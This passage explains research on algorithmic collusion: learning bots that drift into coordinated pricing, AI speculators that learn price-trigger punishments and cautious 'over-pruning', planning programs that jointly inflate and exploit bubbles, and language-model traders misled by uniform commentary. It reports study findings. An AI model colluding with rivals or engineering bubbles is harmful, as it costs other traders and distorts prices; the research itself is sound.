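| 3 | cooperates | competes | 0, 3 | 1.71, 1.83 | 1.71, 1.85 |
| 4 | competes | competes | 1, 1 | 1.71, 1.75 | 1.71, 1.76 |
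| 5 | competes | competes | 1, 1 | 1.71, 1.67 | 1.71, 1.69 |
| 6 | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.74, 1.67 | 1.74, 1.69 |

A's experiment earns 3, which raises its estimate for competing from 1.80 to 1.92. In the same round B gets 0, and its estimate for cooperating falls from 1.90 to 1.71. One experiment has switched both bots to competing. Joint competition earns each bot only 1, so their estimates for competing start to fall. A returns to cooperating in round 3, before B does, and gets 0. After two more rounds of joint competition, both estimates for competing are below 1.71, and the bots return to cooperating in the same round. Later experiments will slowly raise the estimates for competing again.

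By round 5 the estimate of 1.71 for cooperating is much too high, because cooperating against a competing rival yields 0. Neither bot corrects it, because neither cooperates in rounds 4 and 5. A bot would need to receive that 0 six times to bring the estimate below 1, the payoff from joint competition. If it tried cooperating about once every 20 rounds, this would take about 120 rounds, whereas the estimate for competing falls below 1.71 in two rounds.

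### Independent experiments, correlated errors

The two bots experiment at random and independently of each other, but their errors still line up because each bot's payoff depends on both bots' actions. When A tries competing while B cooperates, A's estimate for competing rises and B's estimate for cooperating falls, which makes both bots more likely to compete.

After that, the bots mostly do the same thing at the same time. Each learns that cooperating yields 2 while the other cooperates and that competing yields 1 while the other competes, so it ends up comparing 2 with 1, and cooperating looks better. Competing is still the dominant action, because it yields 3 rather than 2 when the other bot cooperates and 1 rather than 0 when the other bot competes.

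The coupling is mutual because each bot's choices affect the other's payoffs. It needs no common driver, since nothing outside the two bots changes in the example. The bots are synchronised because they switch together, although at irregular times. Their correlated errors also produce strategy drift, as both bots' estimates move away from the truth in the same direction and each bot's choices sustain the other's error. A firm that tested either bot against a fixed opponent would see it learn to compete, as it should.

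Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers: Algorithmic Collusion*, found a related pattern in sellers' programs that run price experiments and ignore their rivals' prices. These programs end up at competitive prices when random noise largely hides the effect of a price change. If each experiment gives a clear result, prices end up higher, possibly as high as a monopolist would charge. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, these programs coordinate through the timing of their experiments, whereas spontaneous coupling occurs even if the timing is completely random.

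### Turning random steps into a solvable system

The table shows one possible run, and a different sequence of experiments would give different numbers. To study the general case, Banchio and Mantegazza imagine the bots updating n times as often, with each update 1/n as large. As n grows, the randomness of individual rounds averages out, and the estimates follow a smooth path set by the average update. This is called a fluid approximation.

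For the two market makers, write C for a bot's estimate for cooperating and D for its estimate for competing, and assume that both bots start with the same estimates. While both have the higher estimate for cooperating, the average changes per round are

change in C = 0.95α × (1.9 − C)
change in D = 0.05α × (2.9 − D).

The factors 0.95 and 0.05 are how often a bot takes each action. The 1.9 is the average payoff from cooperating against a rival that cooperates 95% of the time, 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0, and 2.9 is the same average for competing. While both bots have the higher estimate for competing, the changes are

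change in C = 0.05α × (0.1 − C)
change in D = 0.95α × (1.1 − D).

Suppose C and D are equal, at about 1.89. Under the first pair of equations D rises faster than C, so competing overtakes cooperating, but under the second pair D falls faster than C, so cooperating overtakes competing. The smooth path therefore can't leave the line where C = D, and the bots divide their time between the two actions. D rises by about 0.05α per round of cooperation and falls by about 0.75α per round of competition. These changes balance when there are 15 rounds of cooperation for each round of competition, so the bots favour cooperating about 94% of the time.

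This resting point exists only if experiments are rare enough. In Banchio and Mantegazza's own version of the game, each player has $2 and may put it into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. Coupling requires

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The market makers' payoffs are equivalent to g = 4/3, so they can couple if ε is below about 0.29. At g = 1.8, where joint cooperation is much more attractive, the bots would have to choose at random in about two thirds of rounds to be sure of escaping coupling. The limit does not depend on γ, so giving weight to future payoffs doesn't help them escape.

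Starting estimates also affect whether the bots cooperate. If both market makers begin with an estimate of 0 for cooperating and 1 for competing, the fluid approximation predicts that they will compete from the first round onward. Banchio and Mantegazza tested this dependence at g = 1.8 by running 50 simulations from each of many starting points. The bots cooperated in every run where the approximation predicted cooperation, but also in some runs where it predicted competition, so random fluctuations can lead a pair to cooperate even then.

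The proof requires both bots to start with equal estimates. Without this assumption, the smooth system becomes chaotic, and tiny differences at the start grow until the path is unpredictable. Coupling still appeared in simulations with unequal starts, though less often. In one such run of the smooth system, the two bots' estimates were within half a percent of each other more than 90% of the time.

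### Updating every action at the same speed

Coupling depends on how quickly a program updates one action's estimate compared with another's. Banchio and Mantegazza call an action's share of the total updating speed its relative learning rate. For the market makers, this rate is 95% for the action they currently favour and 5% for the other. The experiments affect coupling only by setting these shares, and programs that use other learning methods with uneven shares can become coupled in the same way.

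If a program updates all its estimates at the same speed, it learns the dominant action, however its opponents behave. This is easy to check in the example. Suppose a bot could work out after every round what the other action would have earned, given what its rival did. Competing would always have earned exactly 1 more. The gap G = D − C would then change in each round to

G + α × (1 − G).

At the start of the table the gap was 1.80 − 1.90 = −0.10. With α = 0.1, one round changes it to +0.01, so the bot switches to competing. The gap then keeps growing towards 1, so the bot never switches back.

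A program can achieve equal speeds without this extra information by giving rare actions more weight. It divides each update by the probability of the action it took, so an experiment that happens in one round in 20 counts 20 times as much. The learning rate must be small, because with α = 0.1, a weight of 20 would move the estimate by twice the distance to the latest payoff and overshoot it.

Banchio and Mantegazza extend the result to some games without a dominant action, if players can find the outcome by repeatedly ruling out actions that are always worse than another. The result does not cover the Minority Game, where agents score all their tables at the same speed and still crowd onto one side. They cannot rule out buying or selling, because neither is always worse than the other.

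Market operators could supply the missing information. In a sealed auction for one item, the operator could tell each bidder afterwards the lowest bid that would have won. The bidder's program can then calculate what any other bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. Google already reports this figure in its auctions for display advertising. Publishing every bid would also work, but Banchio and Mantegazza warn that it might help bidders collude in other ways. They find that the least information a program needs to update all its estimates is a list of the outcomes its bidder could have obtained.

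An exchange with a public order book already reveals much of this. A market maker could use trade records to estimate roughly how much more business it would have won with a narrower spread, but its firm would have to program it to learn from these estimates.

A's firm might earn less if it corrects its bot. While the two market makers are coupled, each earns about 1.89 a round on average. After the correction, A learns to compete all the time, B's bot soon responds by competing too, and A's earnings fall to about 1.05 a round. A firm that judged its programs by profit would probably undo the correction, so this kind of selection can preserve the error.

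### High prices and divided keywords

Banchio and Mantegazza apply the theory to two firms that have no costs and sell the same product at a price of either 0.5 or 2. The number of units customers buy is 3 minus the lower price, all from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. A firm that charges 0.5 against a rival's 2 earns 1.25 and leaves the rival with nothing, so this is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Firms that update only their estimate of what the price they charged earns can stay at 2. If they also work out what the other price would have earned and update that estimate, they always end up at 0.5.

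This helps explain an earlier simulation by the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which two firms with a cost of 2 per unit chose among 100 prices up to 10. Firms that updated one price at a time kept prices well above the competitive level. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that firms with equal updating must settle at one of the two lowest prices above cost, 2.03 or 2.13.

Their other application is to search advertising. Two advertisers can each bid on their own brand's keyword, the rival brand's keyword, and a neutral one. An advertiser gets the most clicks from its own keyword and the fewest from its rival's. If it wins a keyword, it pays the larger of the rival's bid and a minimum price, which is never more than a click is worth to it. Bidding on all three is therefore the dominant action. The learning programs choose only which keywords to bid on, so each has eight possible actions.

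In 32 of 50 simulations, both programs learned to bid on everything. In the other 18 they divided the market, with each bidding on the neutral keyword and its own but not on the rival's. This doubled their expected earnings, from 0.3 to 0.6 a round. Occasionally one program discovered by experimenting that the rival's keyword was profitable, and began to bid there. The rival's earnings dropped, so it went back to bidding on everything, and both earned much less. Their estimates of the earnings from dividing the market stayed high, and eventually both returned to it.

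Coupling can therefore occur with more than two actions and with payoffs that vary randomly from round to round, as a trading bot's would. But coupling was the less common outcome here, and the programs still had very few actions to choose from.

### Mistake or collusion?

Many economists would not call this collusion. In an influential 2020 study of pricing programs, Calvano and colleagues reserved the word for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. The market makers in the example remember the previous round only through their estimates, so they can't punish anyone, and they pass up a profitable action because they have misjudged it.

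Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, offered evidence that too little experimentation can lead to high prices, and suggested that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) traces high prices to simultaneous experiments and slow learning, which can raise prices even when the programs have no memory and no concern for the future. It disputes that the apparent punishments in Calvano and colleagues' simulations kept prices high.

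Banchio and Mantegazza accept that spontaneous coupling is "collusion by mistake" under the narrower definition, but argue that the mistake is systematic and gives each program a reason, based on its own past experience, to keep its price high. From outside, the pattern also looks like a cartel with occasional short price wars. They would therefore count it as collusion, and they consider the legal test, which requires firms to intend to restrict competition, too narrow.

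The two sides largely agree on how the mechanism works, but their disagreement matters as algorithms improve. Better learning should remove high prices that result only from a misjudgement, though it might make them more secure if the programs have learned to punish undercutting.

### More capable learners

Both outcomes are possible when the learners have a little memory. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) studied firms whose Q-learners see the previous round's prices and eventually stop experimenting. They proved that these firms can lock in high prices because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. The same process can lock in the competitive price instead, depending on which prices the firms happened to try. In other cases, the firms learn to punish a rival that undercuts them. Chica and colleagues distinguish this lock-in from spontaneous coupling,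 in which the bots never settle on one price.

Prices lock in only if the algorithms stop experimenting, and a firm in a changing market would have good reason to continue. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore kept the rate of experimentation constant. Their two learners play a Prisoner's Dilemma and remember one round. Because the pair never settles permanently, Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time spent on each strategy and found that the learners can spend most of their time on cooperative ones.

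One of these strategies is "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and competes if they did different things. If one player undercuts the other, both compete in the next round and then cooperate again. With the market makers' payoffs, undercutting once would earn 3 and then 1, the same total as cooperating twice, so the punishment would only just cancel the gain. Meylahn and Schäfer predicted which strategy would dominate by comparing how far apart the learners' estimates are under each one. If the gap is large, random results seldom reverse the order of the estimates, and the strategy lasts. This rule matched most of their simulations.

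In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a much more capable method called soft actor-critic. It uses neural networks, and each update changes its estimates for all prices, including those it didn't charge. High prices could emerge within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. In 36% of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made undercutting for one period unprofitable. In the others, a firm could often gain by undercutting, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

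These results don't contradict the theorem about equal updating speeds, because Frick's programs work differently. They learn only from prices they charged, so they have to estimate the value of the rest. They can also respond to past prices, which the programs in the theorem can't. The results are still evidence against the idea that better learning alone will restore competition. In about a third of simulations, the more capable programs charged high prices, and undercutting for a single round would not have been more profitable.

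If a period lasts an hour, 50,000 periods take nearly six years. A trading bot that learned once a second would need about 14 hours. But a period has to be long enough to measure what the bot's action earned, and a market maker may not know whether buying a stock was profitable until it has resold it.

It is unclear how many real bots learn in any of these ways. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, found little evidence that pricing programs commonly use Q-learning. A similar bias can arise among AI speculators in a simulated securities market, but many of the programs that firms use finish training before they make any decisions. Banchio and Mantegazza expect programs trained in advance to be less prone to coupling. But if a firm retrains its bot every night on the day's trades, the rival's responses still affect the bot's estimates a day later.

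## AI speculators who learn to trade as a group

A speculator on an exchange can't see a rival's orders the way a shop can look up a rival's prices. It sees only the market price, which also reflects orders from people who trade for unrelated reasons. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates such a market with Q-learning programs as the speculators. The programs often learned to trade almost as cautiously as a cartel would. In quiet markets, they did so by reacting to each other through the price. In noisy markets, they did so because unlucky results had taught them all to avoid large orders.

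### A market with hidden orders

The model extends one that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each round, traders buy and sell an asset that expires when the round ends. Its value v is random, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Two speculators know v before they trade. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to v, such as needing cash. Passive investors ignore news about v, selling more the further the price rises above 1 and buying more the further it falls below 1. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who sent them, and sets one price for everybody. It tries to keep its inventory small and the price close to v.

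If there are many passive investors, the price is very nearly

price = 1 + (speculators' orders + noise traders' orders)/ξ,

where ξ is the number of units that passive investors sell for each rise of 1 in the price. The main simulations use ξ = 500, so net purchases of 100 units raise the price by 0.20.

Each speculator is a Q-learning program that chooses among 15 order sizes based on the current value and the previous round's price and value. The model has 10 possible values and 31 price levels, so the program keeps 10 × 10 × 31 × 15 = 46,500 estimates. It chooses at random at first and gradually stops, by which time it has tried each order size about 1.3 million times through random choice alone.

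Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each set of market conditions. Each simulation ran until every program had kept the same strategy for a million rounds in a row, which took between 20 million and about 50 billion rounds.

### What caution is worth

Suppose v is 2, so the asset is worth 1 more than average. If each speculator maximises its own profit, both buy about 167 units. A cartel would have them buy 125 each. Without noise, the model's formulas give one speculator these profits:

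| | Rival buys 125 | Rival buys 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculator buys 125 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| Speculator buys 167 | 69.4 | 55.6 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Large orders push the price closer to the asset's value, which leaves less profit on every unit either speculator buys.

To measure how far the programs get towards a cartel, Dou and colleagues calculate

(actual profit − competitive profit)/(cartel profit − competitive profit).

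This index is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. It averaged about 0.75 when there was very little noise, and the programs earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. The gain is modest because even a perfect cartel of two speculators would raise their profits by only 12.5% in this market.

### Trading cautiously until the price moves too far

In the quiet market, the programs had learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the previous price was about what it would have been if both had traded cautiously. When the price had moved further than that, they traded aggressively for a while.

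The speculators can monitor each other through the price because it depends on the total of everybody's orders. When v is 2 and both speculators buy 125 units, the price is 1.50. If one of them buys 167 instead, the price is 1.58. Neither can see the other's order, but both can tell from a price of 1.58 that someone bought more than usual. The speculator that buys 167 earns an extra 6.9. If both then trade aggressively for one round with v again at 2, each earns 6.9 less than it would have by staying cautious, which cancels the gain.

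Dou and colleagues checked that the trained programs behaved like this by adding an unexpected order from the noise traders, which moved the price against the speculators. When the extra order was 0.25% of a speculator's typical order, the programs on average did not respond. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next round, by a similar amount each time. This suggests a threshold, since an ordinary reaction to price would have grown with the size of the shock. The programs retaliated even though neither speculator had done anything, because they respond to the price and do not represent a rival breaking a deal.

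In another test, the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. That program gained and its rival lost. In the next round, both traded aggressively and did worse than usual. The most convincing test removed the previous price from the information the programs received during training. The index then fell to zero, even though nothing else about the market had changed.

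This coupling is mutual, and it is dynamic because it acts only after the price has left its usual range.

### How the programs learn the rule

Nobody programmed the trigger, and the programs can't reason about threats. Dou and colleagues give a heuristic account of how it arises.

Early in training, both programs mostly choose at random. Against a rival that trades at random, large orders earn more on average, so each program learns to favour them whatever the last price was. Once random choices become rare, both trade aggressively in nearly every round. The price then keeps making large moves, and the programs' profit estimates for rounds that follow such moves settle at a low level.

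Suppose a round follows a modest price move. A large order in that round causes another large move, which leads to low profits afterwards. Q-learning includes those later profits in its estimate for the large order, so that estimate keeps falling. The estimate for a small order barely changes, because the programs hardly ever send one. Eventually the estimate for a large order falls below the estimate for a small one, and both programs start to send small orders after modest price moves. Their profits rise, which reinforces the change. After a large price move, they still mostly send large orders.

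As in spontaneous coupling, the switch depends on an outdated estimate for an action the programs rarely take, but here they end up with a lasting rule that depends on the price. The rule also requires programs that give weight to future profits. When the researchers lowered that weight, the index fell.

### Why noise disables the signal

Noise traders' orders move the price in the same way as speculators' orders. In the quiet market, a typical noise order is 0.1 units and moves the price by 0.0002, so noise is very unlikely to explain a price of 1.58. In the noisy market, a typical noise order is 100 units and moves the price by 0.20. Even if both speculators buy only 125 units, the price will reach 1.58 or more in about a third of rounds. A program that retaliated at that price would often retaliate by mistake, and one with a much higher threshold would miss most of its rival's large orders.

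With ξ = 500, price triggers were the main mechanism when a typical noise order was below about 3 units, and they practically disappeared when it was above about 20. In the noisy market, the programs did not respond to an extra noise order of any size.

Price triggers also fail if there are few passive investors, however little noise there is. The market maker then sets the price close to its best guess of v, based on the orders it receives. Speculators who traded heavily would reveal v and earn nothing, so they keep their orders small enough to be masked by those of the noise traders. As a result, the price is always too noisy to reveal what a rival did.

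### "Artificial stupidity"

In noisy markets, the programs still earned higher profits than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues attribute this to what they call over-pruning, in which the programs abandon aggressive trading after unlucky losses and never test it fairly again.

In the same example with v at 2, suppose noise traders buy 200 units in the same round, which raises the price by 0.40. Two aggressive speculators who would have earned 55.6 each now lose 11.1 each, while two cautious ones still make 12.5 each. If the noise traders had sold 200 units instead, the aggressive pair would have gained more than the cautious pair, so the effect of noise trades should average out over many rounds.

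Good and bad luck don't cancel out, because a program stops collecting results on an action once it rates that action poorly. The learning rate in these simulations is 0.01, so each estimate is roughly an average of the last 200 results. An unlucky run can push the estimate for a large order below the estimate for a small one. The program then stops sending large orders, and late in training it makes too few random choices to correct the mistake. After a lucky run, it keeps sending large orders until the luck averages out. Because only bad luck has a permanent effect, and large orders are more exposed to it, the program ends up behaving as if it disliked risk.

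Dou and colleagues call collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence" and collusion through over-pruning "artificial stupidity". More noise weakens price triggers but strengthens over-pruning, so the collusion index is high in very quiet and very noisy markets and lower in between.

The noisy case shows little sign of a feedback loop. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a round, its rival lost money but did not change its behaviour. Changing the weight the programs put on future profits also made almost no difference. The same noise orders hit both programs, and both learn from their losses in the same biased way, so the noise acts much like a common driver. A program trained without a rival would probably also become too cautious, and earn less as a result. With two programs, the shared error happens to make up for the joint profit they lose by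 competing.

### Who pays, and what happens to prices

With ξ = 500, the speculators' average profit per round was almost the same in quiet and noisy markets, but the money came from different traders. The market maker roughly broke even throughout.

| Typical noise order | Each speculator | Passive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
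| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Most of this profit comes from knowing v. By the model's formulas, competing speculators in the quiet market would still earn about 49 each.

Collusion also affects how well prices reflect value. Dou and colleagues report wider mispricing, lower liquidity and less informative prices. Their formulas give a sense of the size of these effects in the quiet market when v is 2, if both programs always trade the same amount and reach an index of 0.75:

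| | Competition | Learning programs | Perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per speculator | 55.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 |
| Gap between price and value | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Liquidity (cartel = 1) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

A profit gain of about 9% comes with a 25% larger pricing error. The fall in liquidity matters little here, though it looks serious. The paper measures liquidity by how much the market maker's inventory changes when noise traders buy one more unit. Because so many passive investors are ready to trade, that change is less than a millionth of a unit in all three cases. Other traders' orders move the price by practically the same amount as before.

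These comparisons also leave out any benefits of AI trading, such as finding information that people miss. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton in 2023 that judging the overall effect on prices would take a broader investigation.

### Programs that plan a bubble

The programs described so far keep the price too close to its average. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) presents further work with Goldstein and Ji in which learning programs push the price well past the asset's value. These programs have an explicit planning module, which lets them predict how a trade now will change later prices and profits.

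The market is different too. It includes trend-followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but can trade only a limited amount. The informed speculators are few and large enough to move the price.

A made-up example shows how such speculators could profit. A share is worth $100, and every 100 shares bought raise its price by $1. For each dollar the price rises, trend-followers buy another 90 shares in the next round, so the loop gain is 0.9. Two speculators buy 100 shares each, at $102. Trend-followers' purchases then push the price towards $120, a total rise ten times the initial $2. The speculators sell together at $118, for a profit of $16 a share. Their sales set off the same loop in reverse, and the price falls back to $100. The speculators' profit comes from the trend-followers, who bought at about $111.50 on average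 and sold at about $108.50.

One speculator acting alone would buy at $101, sell at $109 and make $8 a share, so buying together doubles the profit on each share. The scheme also depends on strong trend-following. With a loop gain of 0.5, the price would reach only $104, and two speculators selling together would get $102 a share, which is what they paid.

Dou identifies two obstacles that an ordinary cartel doesn't face to the same degree. First, the plan becomes hard to stick to once the bubble is large. In the example, a speculator who sells one round before its partner gets $119 instead of $118. The partner then sells alongside the first trend-followers to switch from buying to selling, and gets $117.10. Each speculator therefore wants to sell first, and if each expects the other to do so, both will want to sell even earlier. Second, punishment is weak. If one speculator never buys at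 the start, no large bubble forms. It then holds no shares that would lose value if its partner sold, so the partner has little to punish it with.

In the simulations, the planning programs overcame both obstacles without communicating. They learned what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules", and when trend-following was strong they settled on creating bubbles and then exploiting them. They also learned to do the reverse, pushing a price too low and then buying back. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a typical path in which the asset's value rises, the programs buy together and push the price above the new value, and then they gradually reduce their positions until the price returns to it. Neither competing speculators nor Q-learners that only react to past results produced this path. Slides by Goldstein (2026) describe the end of such a bubble as a "crash-like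 reversal".

Here the bots amplify a feedback loop that other traders create. Unlike the stubborn majority in the dollar game, they have also learned when to leave. But the result depends on trend-followers who keep coming back. Investors who lost money in every such episode would eventually change their rule or run out of money, and the loop gain would fall.

### Could it happen on a real exchange?

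Collusion through price triggers needs a market with very little noise trading. In the main simulations, the two speculators together typically traded about 270 units a round, and price triggers began to fail at 3 units of noise, or about 1% of that. On most exchanges, far more than 1% of trading presumably comes from people who don't know an asset's exact value. Real speculators don't know it exactly either, and their estimates differ. A speculator unsure of the value can't tell whether a price has moved further than it should have.

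Over-pruning is more plausible in this respect, since noise strengthens it. But both mechanisms took at least 20 million rounds to settle, and in the model a round ends only when the asset expires and everyone learns its value. With contracts that expire every trading day, 20 million rounds would take about 80,000 years. Firms could train their programs in a simulator instead, but their actual rivals would not be in it. More capable methods might also need far fewer rounds, as Frick's pricing programs did.

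Goldstein argues that experiments on algorithms carry over to the real world better than experiments on people, because an algorithm has no way to detect that it is in a laboratory. But even if the program behaves the same way in both places, it learned that behaviour in a simulated market and would learn something different in a real one.

The two speculators also normally used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues tested unequal pairs by giving the programs different learning rates. A lower rate makes learning slower but more accurate. In the quiet market, the programs kept earning more than competitive profits in every combination. In the noisy market, the more accurate learner did much better. Each number is one program's score on the index, and a score above 1 means that program earned more than its share of a cartel's profit.

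| | Rival's rate is 0.1 | Rival's rate is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Own rate is 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Own rate is 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between developers. Each firm gains by improving its program, but if both do so, most of the extra profit disappears. Dou and colleagues expect firms' programs to stay crude anyway, because the programs settled on high learning rates when allowed to choose their own. But engineers would probably set the rate at a real firm, and an engineer who could raise the score from 0.8 to 1.2 would have little reason not to.

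Every pair still consisted of Q-learners with the same information, so the tests don't show whether a Q-learner would develop the same patterns when paired with a very different program or a person.

### Collusion without an agreement

Dou and colleagues define collusion by what traders do. The traders must earn profits above the competitive level, and each must be able to make a short-term gain at the others' expense. Price triggers and over-pruning both meet this definition. Calvano and colleagues' narrower definition would include only price triggers, because over-pruning involves no punishment.

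According to Goldstein, market regulators have relied on evidence of communication or intent, on the view that people can hardly sustain collusion without them. He argues that this approach may have to change because trading programs can collude without either. Dou told Fortune (2025) that regulators such as the SEC aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable. That would give them a reason to act even where nobody had agreed to anything.

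It is less clear what regulators could forbid. An investigator with a copy of a firm's program could check for a price trigger by feeding the program an unusual price and seeing whether it retaliates, much as the researchers did. A program that has become cautious through over-pruning would pass that test, and its orders look like those of a prudent trader. A rule requiring firms to trade more aggressively on their private information would be hard to write and even harder to justify.

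If several firms buy similar programs from one supplier, the older legal idea of a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy might apply. In such a conspiracy, competitors coordinate through a shared supplier without dealing with one another directly. Dou and colleagues make this comparison and add that similar programs make both kinds of collusion easier but aren't strictly necessary for either.

Coordinated bubbles would be at least as hard to prove. A single planning program buys after good news and sells later at a profit, as many honest speculators do. To prove coordination, an investigator would have to compare several firms' orders and know which programs produced them. Goldstein points out that there are no available data on which traders use which algorithms.

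## Language-model traders that make the same mistakes

The Q-learners in Dou and colleagues' simulated markets started with no knowledge and took millions of rounds to settle on a strategy. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can place a sensible order in the first round because it has already learned from an enormous amount of text. A firm can turn one into a trading bot by describing the market in words and asking for a decision. A few companies make most of the leading models and train them on much of the same text, so two firms' bots might misread a piece of news in the same way, even if neither reacts to the other.

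*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable language models make more similar errors. In a simulated market, this similarity did little harm while the traders had good information, but prices went badly wrong when all of them read the same misleading commentary.

### Errors that don't average out

Ross and colleagues split each trader's order into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the asset's value and its price, which pushes the price towards value. The other part, which they call "non-corrective", is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to gloomy news. It is simpler to call this part the error, although some of it may be sensible.

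Suppose each of N traders has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two traders have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the result is

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, which is therefore a floor. Ross and colleagues tested seven models and estimated σ² at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.48.

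| Number of models | Variance of average error if independent | Variance with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 7 | 0.0030 | 0.0116 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.0100 |

With 100 models, the variance of the average error is nearly 50 times what it would be if the errors were independent, so a typical average error is about seven times as large. Even an unlimited number of these models would average out their errors only slightly better than two independent models would.

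Ross and colleagues checked the formula by repeatedly drawing groups of two to eight models from their panel, allowing the same model to appear more than once. The variance followed the predicted curve, but this is a weak test, because repeated draws from seven independent models would also level off, at 0.021/7 = 0.003. However, the estimated floor is more than three times as high, so these seven models seem to share a good part of their errors.

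### Seven models and 64 scenarios

The estimates come from a panel in which seven models each responded to the same 64 descriptions of a market. The descriptions differed in the gap between value and price, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Ross and colleagues averaged each model's orders over five attempts per scenario and fitted a straight line relating those averages to the gap. They then measured how closely the residuals, the parts of the averages that the line did not explain, agreed for each of the 21 pairs of models.

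Pairs of models with higher average capability had more strongly correlated errors. This held whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, or by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people voting for the better of two answers. Capability and shared provider together explained roughly half of the variation between pairs. Two models from the same company were not clearly more alike than two from different companies, which suggests that buying from several suppliers would offer little protection against shared errors.

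The evidence is limited because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can shift more than a quarter of the data. The p-values of 0.001 or less would be convincing if the pairs were 21 separate observations. The evidence for the finding about companies is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs.

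A weak model may also agree less with the others because it is erratic, since errors made almost at random don't correlate with other models' errors. The panel's capability scores on MMLU-Pro ranged from 35% to 88%. Capable models might agree because they all respond sensibly to analysts' pessimism by buying a little less. The method would count this as a shared error, because it treats any departure from a straight-line response to the gap as error.

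Higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean a higher floor either, because the floor is ρσ² and better models may have smaller errors. For example, a weak group with ρ = 0.4 and σ² = 0.03 would have a floor of 0.012, while a strong group with ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 0.01 would have a floor of 0.008. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both quantities, but they report only its effect on correlation, so the panel doesn't fully support their title.

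### Good information, then bad

In the market simulations, copies of a single language model traded alongside noise traders. Each run had 100 rounds, and the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Each language-model trader saw current and recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a slightly noisy estimate of the asset's value.

Prices followed value more closely as language-model traders replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet has the highest capability score of the three but traded most cautiously, buying about 1.15 units of the asset for each unit of gap, compared with 1.51 for Gemini.

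This is a feedback loop, but a stabilising one. Let q be the number of units each trader buys per unit of gap, and d the amount by which the price rises when the average trader buys one unit. If every trader follows this rule and has enough cash, the gap in the next round is

(1 − dq) × the current gap.

With d = 0.5, a gap of 20 shrinks to 4.9 in one round if the traders are Gemini and to 8.5 if they are Sonnet. Gemini's bolder trading closes the gap faster because the market can absorb it. In a market with much less liquidity, where d is 1.5, the Sonnet traders would overshoot by 14.5 and then gradually settle. The Gemini traders would overshoot by 25.3, then by 32 in the other direction, and keep swinging more widely until they ran out of cash or shares. They overshoot because each trader responds to the whole gap as if nobody else were about to do the same. The ranking of the three models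 therefore depends on the market's liquidity as well as how they trade.

In a second set of simulations, Ross and colleagues gave every trader eight pieces of commentary each round. When the commentary was a neutral mixture, the traders still kept the price close to value. When all eight pieces said the value estimate was 25–30% too high, the average gap between price and value rose steeply with the share of language-model traders. With only language models trading, the gap reached five to seven times the baseline, much wider than in a market made up entirely of noise traders.

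Just after the value jumps to 120, the price is still near 100. A trader who believes the estimate therefore buys, while one who believes the commentary thinks the asset is worth only about 92 to 96 and sells. Every order pushed the price towards value when the commentary was neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when it was misleading.

But the commentary also instructed the traders to use the lower estimate. A model that followed instructions would produce this result without misjudging the market. The experiment needed commentary that made the same claim but left the traders to decide how to respond, to distinguish persuasion from obedience. It would also be useful to know what happens when two of the eight pieces disagree. Ross and colleagues ran each condition with only three random seeds, and each market contained only one kind of language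 model. The small number of seeds matters less than the lack of variety in models, because an effect this large is unlikely to be luck.

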